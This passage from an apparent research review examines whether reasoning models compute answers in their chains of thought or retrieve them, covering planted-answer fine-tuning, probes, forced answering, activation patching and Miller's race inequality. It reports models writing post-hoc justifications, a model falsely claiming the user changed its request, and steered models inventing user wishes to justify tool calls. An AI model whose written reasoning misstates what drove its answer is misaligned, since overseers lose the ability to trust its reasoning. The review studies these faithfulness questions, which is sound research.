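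Distilled models had higher rates of both kinds than the models classed as trained with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues say this is because distillation teaches models to memorise answers, while reinforcement learning teaches them to reason. But the two groups also differ in developer, underlying model and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

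Distilled models use what they write. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, compared three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with the full model on MATH-500, with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning raised the distilled models' accuracy by about 10% and the full model's by about 5%. If the distilled models mostly retrieved their answers, they should have gained less than the full model.

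### The post-hoc explanation rate

Models that gave a planted answer often wrote an argument for it. One question was which employee right is now protected by rules on occupational health, safety and the environment. R1-Llama-8B originally chose "healthy and safe working conditions". After "work-life balance" was planted as the answer, the model wrote that safety was a traditional concern and that the question was probably about something more modern, then chose "work-life balance".

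To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues define

post-hoc explanation rate = share of questions on which the final answer is the planted one and the chain of thought also concludes with it.

The rate was much higher for distilled models and fell with model size. The researchers infer that distilled models lack genuine reasoning ability and invent justifications for answers they have retrieved.

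The rate can never exceed *T*, because it counts only questions on which the model gave the planted answer. A model that rejects every planted answer scores zero, even if it would have defended any that it accepted. Dividing the rate by *T* would better measure how readily a model justifies a planted answer once it has given it.

The definition also doesn't establish that the explanation was post hoc, because the answer may not have been fixed before the model wrote the derivation. Another of the paper's examples concerns the Krebs cycle, a set of energy-releasing reactions that takes place in the matrix, the innermost part of a mitochondrion. After the planting, R1-Qwen-7B wrote that the cycle took place in the space between the mitochondrion's two membranes, and gave that as its answer. The training may have fixed the answer in advance and led the model to write an argument for it. It may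 also have given the model a false belief, which the model recalled while reasoning and used to reach its answer. In that case, the derivation would still cause the answer, despite having a false premise.

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) gives a clearer example of a chain of thought that adapts to an outside influence. The experimenters asked R1-Qwen-7B for a haiku about a quark while adding the concept "antibiotic" to its internal activations. The model falsely wrote that the user had corrected the request from a quark to antibiotics, and it produced a haiku about antibiotics. The paper describes the reasoning as an amplifier because the model elaborates a small internal change over hundreds of tokens. On that account, the chain of thought contains a false explanation but also helps produce the final result.

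### Attention heads that predict the winner

Wang and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model that determine which influence prevails. For each attention head, they trained a small classifier to predict from the head's activity whether the interference had succeeded. The most informative heads were in the middle layers, mainly layers 12 to 16 in R1-Llama-8B and 15 to 20 in R1-Qwen-7B.

To test whether these heads affect the answer, the researchers used activation patching on R1-Llama-8B with mathematics and logic questions. Where the fine-tuned model had given the planted answer, they replaced the activity of the most informative 5% of heads with their activity in the original model. This restored the original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. Patching in the opposite direction produced the planted answer in 89.5% of cases, compared with 2.1%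 for random heads.

This is strong evidence that the heads matter, but it doesn't establish the paper's claim that they control whether the model uses retrieval or reasoning. They may only carry the answer. If a head passes on "B" in one run and "C" in another, moving its activity from the first run to the second will tend to change the answer to "B", whether retrieval or reasoning produced that "B".

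Zhang and colleagues' work makes this explanation plausible. They found that many of the attention heads that attend most from the final answer to the chain of thought are in roughly the same layers, 8 to 16 in R1-Llama-8B and 14 to 22 in R1-Qwen-7B. They also ran pairs of prompts that differed in one detail, such as whether a shape was a pentagon, with 5 sides, or a hexagon, with 6. Patching the activations of the key token in the chain of thought moved the model's preference up to about halfway from one answer to the other. This effect faded in the middle layers, while the effect of patching tokens just before the final answer grew. Information about the answer therefore seems to move from the chain of thought to the end of the text in these layers.

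To test whether the heads select a route or carry an answer, one could copy their activity from one question into the model's processing of another. If they select a route, activity from a question where the model followed its reasoning over its memory should make it do the same on the new question. If they carry an answer, the copied activity should push the model towards the first question's answer.

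Wang and colleagues also tracked the scores of the original and planted answers as R1 models reasoned, by making the fine-tuned model complete "The correct answer is (" after each step. In two examples where reasoning prevailed, the planted answer's score started high and steadily fell, while the original answer's score rose above it. In two others, where the planted answer prevailed, its score was higher throughout.

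The gradual change fits a pooling model better than a pure race. But each step also adds text to the model's input, so a rising score may reflect the progress of a single calculation. In the examples where the planted answer led throughout, the chain of thought may have had no effect on the answer, or it may have supported the planted answer from the start.

### Training a model to forget its answers

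If models can retrieve answers during reinforcement learning, they can earn rewards without reasoning well. GRPO, the method in the experiments with random rewards, generates a group of responses to each question and gives each one the credit

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. In a group of eight responses, the model reaches four correct answers by reasoning, retrieves two more from memory and gets two wrong. The average reward is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.87, and each correct response gets a credit of about 0.58, whether it was reasoned or retrieved. If the two retrieved answers had been wrong, each of the four reasoned ones would have received a credit of 1. Correct retrieval therefore reduces the credit for reasoning.

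Wang and colleagues' remedy, FARL, adds an unlearning step after the reinforcement learning updates. This step makes the model less likely to give the stored answer straight after the question, but the model is still rewarded for reaching that answer by reasoning. They trained two distilled models on 1,353 mathematics and logic questions and compared FARL with ordinary reinforcement learning and with training on correct answers alone. The first two columns of results are from tests where the misleading sentence and the planted answer disagreed.

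| Model and training | Follows the sentence | Gives the planted answer | Accuracy in mathematics and logic | Accuracy in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, no further training | 37.8% | 38.1% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| Answers only | 39.2% | 31.1% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.9% | 26.2% | 86.9% | 74.5% |
| FARL | 19.7% | 23.4% | 89.1% | 75.7% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, no further training | 76.2% | 5.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
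| Answers only | 73.5% | 7.3% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 23.1% | 93.2% | 71.2% |
| FARL | 29.5% | 20.1% | 92.4% | 72.4% |

FARL raised R1-Llama-8B's accuracy in mathematics and logic by 16.6 percentage points, but ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 14.4 of them. For R1-Qwen-7B, adding the unlearning step slightly lowered accuracy in those subjects. In other subjects, it raised both models' accuracy by 1.2 points. These modest gains don't show that retrieval had been seriously holding back reinforcement learning. The researchers also report that models rely on memory least in mathematics.

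The results for R1-Qwen-7B also count against the claim that reinforcement learning makes models rely less on retrieval. After this training, the model gave the planted answer almost four times as often as before. One possible reason is that it followed the misleading sentence less often, which left more questions on which the planted answer could win. The paper reports that FARL reduced the two rates for this model by 60.4% overall, but their sum fell from 82.1% to 49.6%, a reduction of about 40%. The 60.4% figure is the proportion that remained.

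### Answers supplied in the prompt

Researchers can also create a conflict between an answer and a derivation without changing the model, by putting both in the prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, using the 158 altered problems that Yan and colleagues wrote. (This is not the team that tested MATH-500 for contamination.) One problem asks how many corners a square has after someone removes one of its sides. The correct answer is four, but models tend to say five, which would be right if someone had cut off a corner.

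The researchers gave models the correct answer, a chain of thought leading to it, or neither. They had produced each chain of thought by showing a model the answer and having it write the reasoning. In one version they replaced every mention of the answer with a blank, and in another they removed every sentence that revealed it. They tested ten models but could run every condition only on the five whose reasoning was visible. The table gives the average accuracy of those five.

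| What the prompt contains besides the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 89.5% |
| A chain of thought that includes the answer | 77.0% |
| The same chain with the answer blanked out | 57.8% |
| The same chain without any sentence that reveals the answer | 46.5% |
| Nothing | 28.6% |

Wu and colleagues call this effect answer anchoring, and they infer that models' memories are tied more to final answers than to patterns of reasoning. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion about memory, because the answer was in the prompt and the model only had to copy it. A model should do at least as well with the correct answer in front of it as with a partial derivation. The reasoning also helped, raising accuracy by 18 percentage points even without the sentences that revealed the answer.

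The experiment on conflicting information is more useful. Each problem was altered from a familiar one so that its answer changed, and the researchers used the original's answer or chain of thought as the wrong information in the prompt. When both the answer and the reasoning were wrong, the five models averaged 8.1% accuracy. Correct reasoning with a wrong answer raised this to 41.4%, and a correct answer with wrong reasoning raised it to 56.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied much more on the answer (64.6% against 25.3%), while one version of Grok 3 Mini relied on the two almost equally (55.1% against 51.9%). Both kinds of information influenced the models, but both came from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test computation against stored knowledge.

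Warnings reduced the influence of the supplied answer without removing it. When a note falsely stated that the correct answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 51.3%, still more than double its score without any help. OpenAI's o3 fell from 86.1% to 7.2%, below the 25.9% it scored when given only the problem, probably because it followed the warning and ruled out the correct answer.

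Across all ten models, only about 20% of responses explicitly referred to the supplied answer, although it had roughly tripled accuracy. Many of the other responses gave a derivation with no sign that the model had the answer from the start.

Developers sometimes produce such derivations on purpose. They give a model a question and a good answer, ask it to write the reasoning in between, and use the result to train another model. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much the visible answer shapes what the model writes. One of their measures is

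trajectory anchoring = average of (uncertainty about the next token without the answer − uncertainty with the answer),

taken over the tokens of the derivation. A high value means that seeing the answer makes the model much surer of what to write next, even where the text never mentions the answer.

Peng and colleagues found that telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end removed some of the answer's wording from the derivation but increased trajectory anchoring. They suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it, much as people who try not to think of something keep thinking of it. Having the model first write an abstract outline, with steps such as "calculate the ratio" and no values, reduced the answer's influence by all three of their measures. When models were also trained to write such outlines, performance was up to 10 points better than with the instruction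 to hide the answer. The answer's influence matters for distillation because a student model that learns from derivations written towards a known answer will have to solve new problems without one.

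## How early does a model settle on the answer it goes on to derive?

A model that sees the answer in its prompt can write a derivation towards it. It could do the same with an answer of its own if it settled on one soon after reading the question. The finished text would look the same whether or not the model had settled early, so researchers try to find out what it would have answered at earlier points. One method is forced answering, which cuts the chain of thought short and makes the model answer. Another is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activations.

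### Cutting the chain of thought short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used forced answering on eight multiple-choice tests. They had an assistant model with 175 billion parameters write 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each. They cut each chain at every possible point, including before the first sentence, and checked whether the model gave the same answer as it did with the whole chain.

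The summary score is roughly the average share of cut-off points at which the answer differed. A score of 0 would mean the model's answer never changed after it read the question.

| Test | Score | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

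The full chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy and two other science tests. On LogiQA it often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so it must have turned about as many right answers wrong as it corrected. The score therefore measures how much the written steps influence the answer, whether or not they help. When the researchers inserted a mistake into a chain and let the model continue from there, the tests ranked in almost the same order.

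Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their written steps in most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) applied their measure to three families of open models and suggested that larger models may already hold in their weights the knowledge that the steps spell out. If so, a low score partly reflects how easy the questions are for the model. On ARC Easy, one model was right 96% of the time without written steps, so the steps could correct few of its answers.

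### Performative reasoning

Reasoning models write far more than four sentences, which leaves more room for steps that come after the answer is settled. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such steps in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. They used forced answering, a probe and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to predict the final answer from each point in the chain of thought. Gemini read the text so far and either named the answer the reasoning had settled on or reported that there was none yet.

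Ordinary probes, which examine the activations at a single token, did little better than chance. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which combines the activations from all the tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each. They trained it on questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and tested it on other MMLU-Redux questions and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Every question had four options.

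On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, while the model reading the text could not name it until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model's answer is already readable from its activations but the model keeps writing as if it were undecided. In one example, R1 was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before R1 wrote anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change.

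To measure the difference between the two sets of questions, they compared how fast the methods improved:

performativity rate = |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the text reader's accuracy|,

averaged over the chain in steps of 5%. Suppose that between the start and end of a chain the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and the text reader's from 10% to 95%. With the length of the chain counted as 1, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.85, and the rate is 0.70. If both rise steadily from 30% to 90%, the rate is 0. It is not the share of tokens that the model could have left out. It would also be 0 if the probe stayed 40 percentage points ahead throughout, so it can miss a constant gap.

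| Model and questions | Probe against text reader | Forced answering against text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's rate fell almost to zero on the harder questions, but GPT-OSS's fell only by about half, so the evidence that hard questions lead to genuine reasoning comes mainly from R1. The probe may have started slowly on GPQA-Diamond because it was trained on the other set, but forced answering needs no training and gave similar results.

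"Performative" may also be too strong a word for some of these chains. The researchers told the text reader to wait until the text supported an answer, so it would lag behind any writer who shows the working before the conclusion. A student who suspects the answer is B and still goes through the other options isn't necessarily pretending to reason.

The probe could predict the answer earlier in larger models, which fits previous results on model size. For distilled versions of R1 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy on MMLU-Redux stayed flat for much of the chain and then rose. For the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion, it began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half. For the full R1 model, with 671 billion, it quickly became high. Size may not be the only cause, since only the distilled models learned by imitating R1's outputs.

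### Changes of mind

Reasoning models often write that they should reconsider, or that they have just realised something. Boppana and colleagues found that in 215 of R1's 522 chains on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%. About 2.0% of the steps in these chains contained a reconsideration, a realisation or a return to an earlier point, compared with 4.5% in the other chains. If these remarks were only for show, they should be as common when the answer is already settled as when it isn't.

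This suggests that some of the written doubts reflect real uncertainty. According to the paper's summary, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but that is hard to reconcile with a difference of about two to one.

The timing was also inconsistent. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was twice as likely to write a reconsideration in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. This pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The results also changed considerably when the researchers changed the number of steps or the threshold for a large shift.

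In one case, where R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code, the text and the probe did change together. R1's reasoning first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38 the reasoning turned to how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. A model may therefore still change an answer that a probe can read with high confidence.

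### Stopping early

If the answer is settled, stopping the chain there should reduce accuracy only slightly. Boppana and colleagues tested this by ending the chain once the probe's confidence passed a threshold and taking the probe's prediction as the answer. In their summary, they report using up to 80% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% fewer on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. In their detailed results for R1, the reductions are 68% and 50%, both with 97% of the original accuracy. The reduction depends on the threshold, which may be why the figures differ.

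The 50% saving on GPQA-Diamond makes the two sets of questions look less different. R1's performativity rate there was almost zero, yet it could have skipped half of its reasoning with little loss. A chain can contain necessary reasoning and still continue long after that reasoning is done.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models by tracking the scores of possible answers at the end of each step. The models usually went from short-lived guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. The steps after this "commitment boundary" left the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping at the boundary shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. This would help explain why Zhao and colleagues found that most written steps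 have very little effect on the answer.

A sudden jump could come from the last step of a calculation or from recalling a fact that decides the question. The scores also moved more gradually in the four examples that Wang and colleagues tracked in models with planted answers, so the change may not always be sudden.

### When models solve multi-step arithmetic

Exam questions leave it unclear how much work an answer requires. Arithmetic problems allow more control, because the researcher knows every intermediate result. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, used problems such as

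A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

After three worked examples, the model writes out the equations, finds that B = 5 and concludes that A = 6. An earlier version of the study found that models had solved simple parts of the problem before writing any steps.

The group's latest version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), concludes instead that models work out both the intermediate and the final answers while writing the steps. Before the steps began, the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, read B with 50.5% accuracy and A with 17.9%. Both figures reached 100% during the steps. Across nine models, accuracy for B before the steps ranged from 29% to 67%.

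A stricter test of the probes may explain the change. The researchers trained each probe on 10,000 problems, but only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a single-digit result. A probe that repeatedly saw 2 + 3 with the label 5 could learn to predict 5 from those two digits, even if the model had not yet added them. The 2026 version tests each probe only on equations that were absent from its training problems, so memorising equations does not help.

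When a problem stated that B = 2, the probes could also read this value perfectly before the steps began. Their accuracy never exceeded 44% for a value C that the answer did not depend on. The models therefore seem to calculate mainly the values needed for the answer.

Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching, replacing the activations for one equation at a time with those from a different problem. Doing this in the written steps often changed the final answer to the other problem's, while doing it in the question had little effect. Each step depended mainly on the most recent place the model had written the information used in that step.

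This is good evidence that the written steps matter in these problems, but the format makes that result more likely. The model copies "B = 2 + 3" into its chain before solving it. When the researchers changed the activations for the equation in the question, they left this copy intact, so the model could still work from it. A model that had to answer immediately might use the question's activations more. The probes also partly succeeded before the model wrote the steps, which suggests that it had already begun some of the calculation.

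Written steps also seem to help with longer sums. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied how Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, adds numbers of up to six digits. The fully trained version completed more correct answers as its output limit rose, especially for longer numbers. All versions of the model answered more accurately when given the fully trained version's written steps than when given those of earlier versions. The steps therefore contained something useful for reaching the answer, but neither result shows when the model settled on that answer.

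### Decisions made before any reasoning

Some of a model's choices can be predicted before it has written anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a reasoning model would use a tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first token of reasoning, a probe could usually predict which requests would lead to a tool call. When comparing a request that led to a call with one that didn't, the probe ranked the first higher more than 90% of the time for both models and both sets.

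The probe's accuracy dropped about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly perfect by the end. Its predictions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time. In the other cases, the decision may have changed during the reasoning.

To test whether the early signal affects the decision, the researchers compared activations before responses with and without a tool call and computed a steering direction from the difference, much as Hong and colleagues had done for reasoning and memory. Adding this direction should encourage tool calls, and subtracting it should suppress them. The table shows how often their strongest steering reversed the decision. Each figure is based on 100 requests.

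| Model and requests | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task never reversed a decision, so the effect did not come from disturbing the activations in general.

The reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control, Qwen3-4B normally responded that it could not play music. Under steering, its reasoning noted the same problem but concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the responses with and without steering, and for Qwen3-4B on When2Call they agreed on how to classify 58 of the induced tool calls. In 53 of these, the model had made up facts or wishes that the user never expressed,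 and in the other five it had acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it.

The steering results don't establish that the decision was fixed before the reasoning. The researchers computed the steering direction from activations before the reasoning began, but they kept applying it while the model wrote, so it could have worked by influencing the reasoning. The results for Qwen3-4B support this possibility. With its reasoning switched off, the strongest steering reversed only 18% to 29% of decisions. If the written reasoning merely justified a decision that was already final, switching it off should have made little difference.

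The probe could also have detected a feature of the request rather than a decision. Some requests came with no tools, or with none that suited the task, and a probe that detected this could predict that the model would not call a tool. To show that the model had decided, the probe would have to predict the model's choices better than one could from the request alone.

### What a probe may be reading

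A similar problem affects probes for answers. When a model weighs several options in its chain of thought, its activations must contain the information needed to write each option's name just before it does so. A probe could pick up this information and appear to have found the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon tested for this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026) by training separate probes to predict the next option the model would name and its final answer.

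They used logic puzzles with several possible answers and looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong answer, in cases where it had not yet named the right one.

| Model | Next option named | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (chance 23.4%) | 22.1% (chance 18.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% (chance 24.4%) | 24.0% (chance 19.2%) |

The probes could predict which option the models were about to mention but could hardly predict which they would choose. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe predicted the final answer no better than chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but with 86% accuracy one token before.

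Han and colleagues also replaced the activations just before one option's name with those from just before another's. The model then named the second option 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. The information the probe could read therefore strongly affected the next few words but had almost no effect on the final answer.

The results were very different for Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, with a probe like the one Boppana and colleagues used. The final answer was easier to predict than the next letter. The probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next letter beat it by 23. Even before the model had mentioned any letter, the advantage for the final answer was 40 points. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct letter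 12% of the time, so its predictions reflected something about what the model would say, not just which option was right.

This makes it less likely that the early predictions in *Reasoning Theater* came only from upcoming words. But the puzzles and the MMLU test used different models, probes and positions in the text, so it is unclear why their results differ. Han and colleagues tried to test the same models on both tasks under matching conditions, but some of the probes failed to train properly.

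A probe may correctly read information that the model does not use to produce its answer. In Dalton's study, probes could read the carries in an addition from the model's activations, before and during the written steps. Dalton then tried to change a carry by copying activations from another sum, in 64 cases where this should have altered exactly one digit of the answer. This never produced the expected result. A method that learned which part of the activations to swap succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases. The model may store carries in a form that these methods could not alter, or it may not use the information that the probes found.

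### Early answers and remembered answers

A probe that predicts the final answer from the start of a reasoning chain may be detecting only a first guess. If, for example, the guess matches the final answer on 85% of questions, the probe can reach 85% accuracy whether the later steps test the guess or only add an explanation for it. The difference would show in the other 15%, where a model that tests its guess should usually replace a wrong answer with a right one.

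Multiple-choice questions make early guesses look better than they are. Someone who rules out two of four options and picks between the others at random will be right half the time without working out the answer. If the question had no options, the same partial knowledge might produce almost no correct answers. This is one reason to be cautious in comparing results on MMLU, where a probe chooses among four letters, with results on the arithmetic problems, where it chooses among ten digits.

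A model that settles on an answer early may have calculated it rather than recalled it. Boppana and colleagues attribute the early answers on MMLU-Redux largely to recall, which is plausible for questions about historical terms. But models can also add numbers and connect several facts inside their forward passes, without writing anything, and a probe would detect those answers early too. A model may also recall a fact only late in its chain, as when Gemini-2.5-Flash listed the kings of Nepal until it reached the tenth. When an answer becomes readable is therefore better evidence of whether the model needed the written steps than of whether it retrieved or computed the answer.

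Early answers are also hard to interpret as the end of a race. If memory had finished first on the Python question, R1 should have kept the answer for Python 2. Instead, it continued reasoning and replaced that answer, so either there was no race or it was not over when the probe reached 90% confidence.

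## How can one tell which route produced an answer?

Several tests together can narrow down which route produced an answer, especially on a conflict problem, but no single test can identify it. Testing whether memory and calculation race each other requires many answers and the statistical tests that psychologists apply to response times.

### Diagnosing one answer

Suppose thousands of web pages contain this school problem: "A library shelf holds 40 books, a librarian adds 3 boxes of 12, and readers borrow 6. How many books are on the shelf?" The answer is 40 + 36 − 6 = 70. In an altered version, the readers return 6 books, and the answer is 40 + 36 + 6 = 82. The arithmetic is no harder, so a model that answers 70 may be remembering the original.

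A researcher can ask for an immediate answer, then apply forced answering after each step as the model writes a derivation. The researcher can also change "40 + 36 = 76" to "40 + 36 = 86", delete everything after it and let the model continue. A model that relies on the written total should then answer 92. The table shows seven possible patterns, and each entry is the most common answer over many runs.

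| Immediate answer | After "3 × 12 = 36" | After "40 + 36 = 76" | Full derivation | After changing 76 to 86 | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 70 | Reaches 82, but the model answers 70 | 70 | Recall |
| Varies | Varies | 82 | Adds 6, answers 82 | 92 | Computation in the written steps |
| 70 | 70 | 82 | Adds 6, answers 82 | 92 | Recall, later corrected |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | Subtracts 6, answers 70 | 70 | Post-hoc explanation of a recalled answer |
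| 70 | 70 | 70 | Subtracts 6, answers 70 | 80 | Ambiguous: a wrong calculation, with or without recall |
| 82 | 82 | 82 | Adds 6, answers 82 | 82 | Ambiguous: internal computation, or recall of the altered problem |
| 82 | 82 | 82 | Adds 6, answers 82 | 92 | Ambiguous: the steps can change the answer but may not be needed |

Two of these patterns have the same derivation, in which the model subtracts 6 and gets 70, so only the edit distinguishes them. An answer of 80 when the total is 86 shows that the model is using its own subtraction, whereas an answer of 70 shows that it isn't. The model that answers 80 may have remembered the method of the original problem or misread "return", and its early answers of 70 could come from the same wrong calculation inside a forward pass.

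Changing the 40 books in the question to 50 can help show which route produced the answer. Adding 6 at the end now gives 92 and subtracting 6 gives 80, so an immediate answer of 70 would almost certainly be recalled. An answer of 80 would be less informative, because the new number may also make the original problem harder to recall.

If the model answers 82 from the start, the altered version may have been in its training data. Fresh versions with other numbers can test this, since only a model that computes should get them right immediately. If a model corrects the edited step, 40 + 36 = 86, and returns to 82, the edit doesn't show whether it had used the original step.

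The derivation must also stop before it states the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, put errors into the last third of 300 worked solutions to GSM8K problems and gave the solutions to Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line. The model had seemed to rely on the last steps, but it relied mostly on the stated answer. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line, models with about 7 billion parameters almost never answered correctly, though a model with 32 billion followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time.

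Garcia recommends checking how well the model does with the question alone, noting where the solution states its answer, and inserting errors at every position in the solution. Position matters because in 60 artificial problems whose solutions never restated the answer, the errors that lowered accuracy were those in the first third, which cut it by 77 points.

### Miller's race model inequality

In 1982 the psychologist Jeff Miller published a limit on how much a race between two processes can gain over either process alone. Miller (1986), in *Timecourse of coactivation in bimodal divided attention*, restates it for experiments in which people press a key as soon as they see a plus sign or hear a tone. People respond faster when both signals come together, and a race would produce some of this gain. If *T* is the time of the response, then for any time *t*

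P(*T* ≤ *t* with both routes) ≤ P(*T* ≤ *t* with the first alone) + P(*T* ≤ *t* with the second alone).

This holds because, in a race, a response by time *t* means that at least one process has finished by then, and the chance that at least one of two events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

For a language model, *t* could be a token budget and *T* the number of tokens before a correct answer. Suppose retrieval alone answers 30% of problems correctly within the budget, and computation alone answers 25%. With both routes available, a race could produce at most 55%, so a result of 70% would be evidence against a race. The routes would reach 55% only if they never succeeded on the same problem. If their successes were independent, they would reach 30% + 25% − 7.5% = 47.5%. Miller's limit doesn't assume independence, so a result of 50% would be compatible with a race.

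Pooling can exceed the limit because it has a different stopping rule. In Miller's comparison with runners, a race ends when one runner has covered the whole distance, while pooling ends when the distances covered by both add up to it. If the distance is 100 metres and the runners have covered 60 and 50 when the budget runs out, neither has finished, but their total is 110. A pooling model can therefore answer problems in time that neither route alone could.

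People exceeded the limit in Miller's 1982 experiments, mainly among their fastest responses. In a 1986 study, he sometimes delayed one of the signals and analysed 40 blocks of trials from each of two people. Both responded faster to tones than to plus signs, and they exceeded the limit by the most when the plus sign came 67 to 100 milliseconds before the tone.

The timing matters for language models because a model may recall an answer before it writes anything but need hundreds of tokens to calculate one. When one route nearly always finishes first, the other can add little under any architecture, and the test will probably miss any pooling. Giving the slower route a head start of *d* tokens would make the test more sensitive. A researcher could do this by supplying the cue for recall only after the model had written some of its steps. The limit then becomes

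P(*T* ≤ *t* with both) ≤ P(*T* ≤ *t* with the slower alone) + P(*T* ≤ *t* − *d* with the faster alone).

The budget also has to be tight, because no result can exceed the sum of the two separate rates once that sum reaches 100%. *Redundant signals effect*, a tutorial on Miller's test, therefore advises testing the faster responses. It also warns against dropping trials without a response. If a person responds in time on three trials out of ten and never responds on two others, the rate is three out of ten, not three out of eight. *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark for models that process sound, already uses a suitable scoring rule. It counts an answer only if it is correct and the reasoning fits the token budget, and it treats a response with no recoverable reasoning as a failure.

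A result within the limit doesn't establish a race. A selection model can't exceed the limit either, since each of its correct answers comes from one route, and a pooling model may stay within it if the routes add little to each other.

### Isolating a route and correcting for guesses

The separate rates are useful only if each route works the same way alone as it does alongside the other. Psychologists call this assumption context invariance. Experimenters protect it by mixing the types of trial at random. Otherwise, someone who knew that every trial in a block would include a tone might close their eyes and listen, which is a different task.

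The assumption is harder to defend for language models. Forbidding written steps may not isolate retrieval, because the model can still calculate inside a forward pass. It also removes tokens that may help the model recall, as Gekhman and colleagues found. Suppose retrieval succeeds on 30% of problems when the model must answer immediately, but would succeed on 45% while the model writes. The true limit is then 45% + 25% = 70%, so the observed 70% is no longer evidence against a race.

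Changing the instructions is risky too. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on questions where a fact in the prompt contradicted one the model had memorised. The wording of the question alone could change the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points, and unrelated filler could have the same effect as text that supported the fact in the prompt. If a researcher uses one prompt to isolate retrieval and another to isolate computation, any difference in the results may therefore come from the wording of the prompts.

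The routes may also exchange information before either finishes. *An Interactive Race Model of Divided Attention* (1991) contrasts independent races, in which only the winner activates the response, with models that pool the signals by adding them together. An interactive race lies between these because its processes can influence each other. It can also exceed Miller's limit. Such exchanges are hard to rule out in a transformer, whose components share a residual stream. Exceeding the limit would therefore rule out a race between separate, unchanged routes, but it would not by itself show that the transformer pools their signals.

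Lucky guesses bias the test in the other direction. They raise both of the separate rates but only one combined rate, so the limit comes out too high. The remedy is to include questions on which neither route can work and add the success rate on those to the left-hand side:

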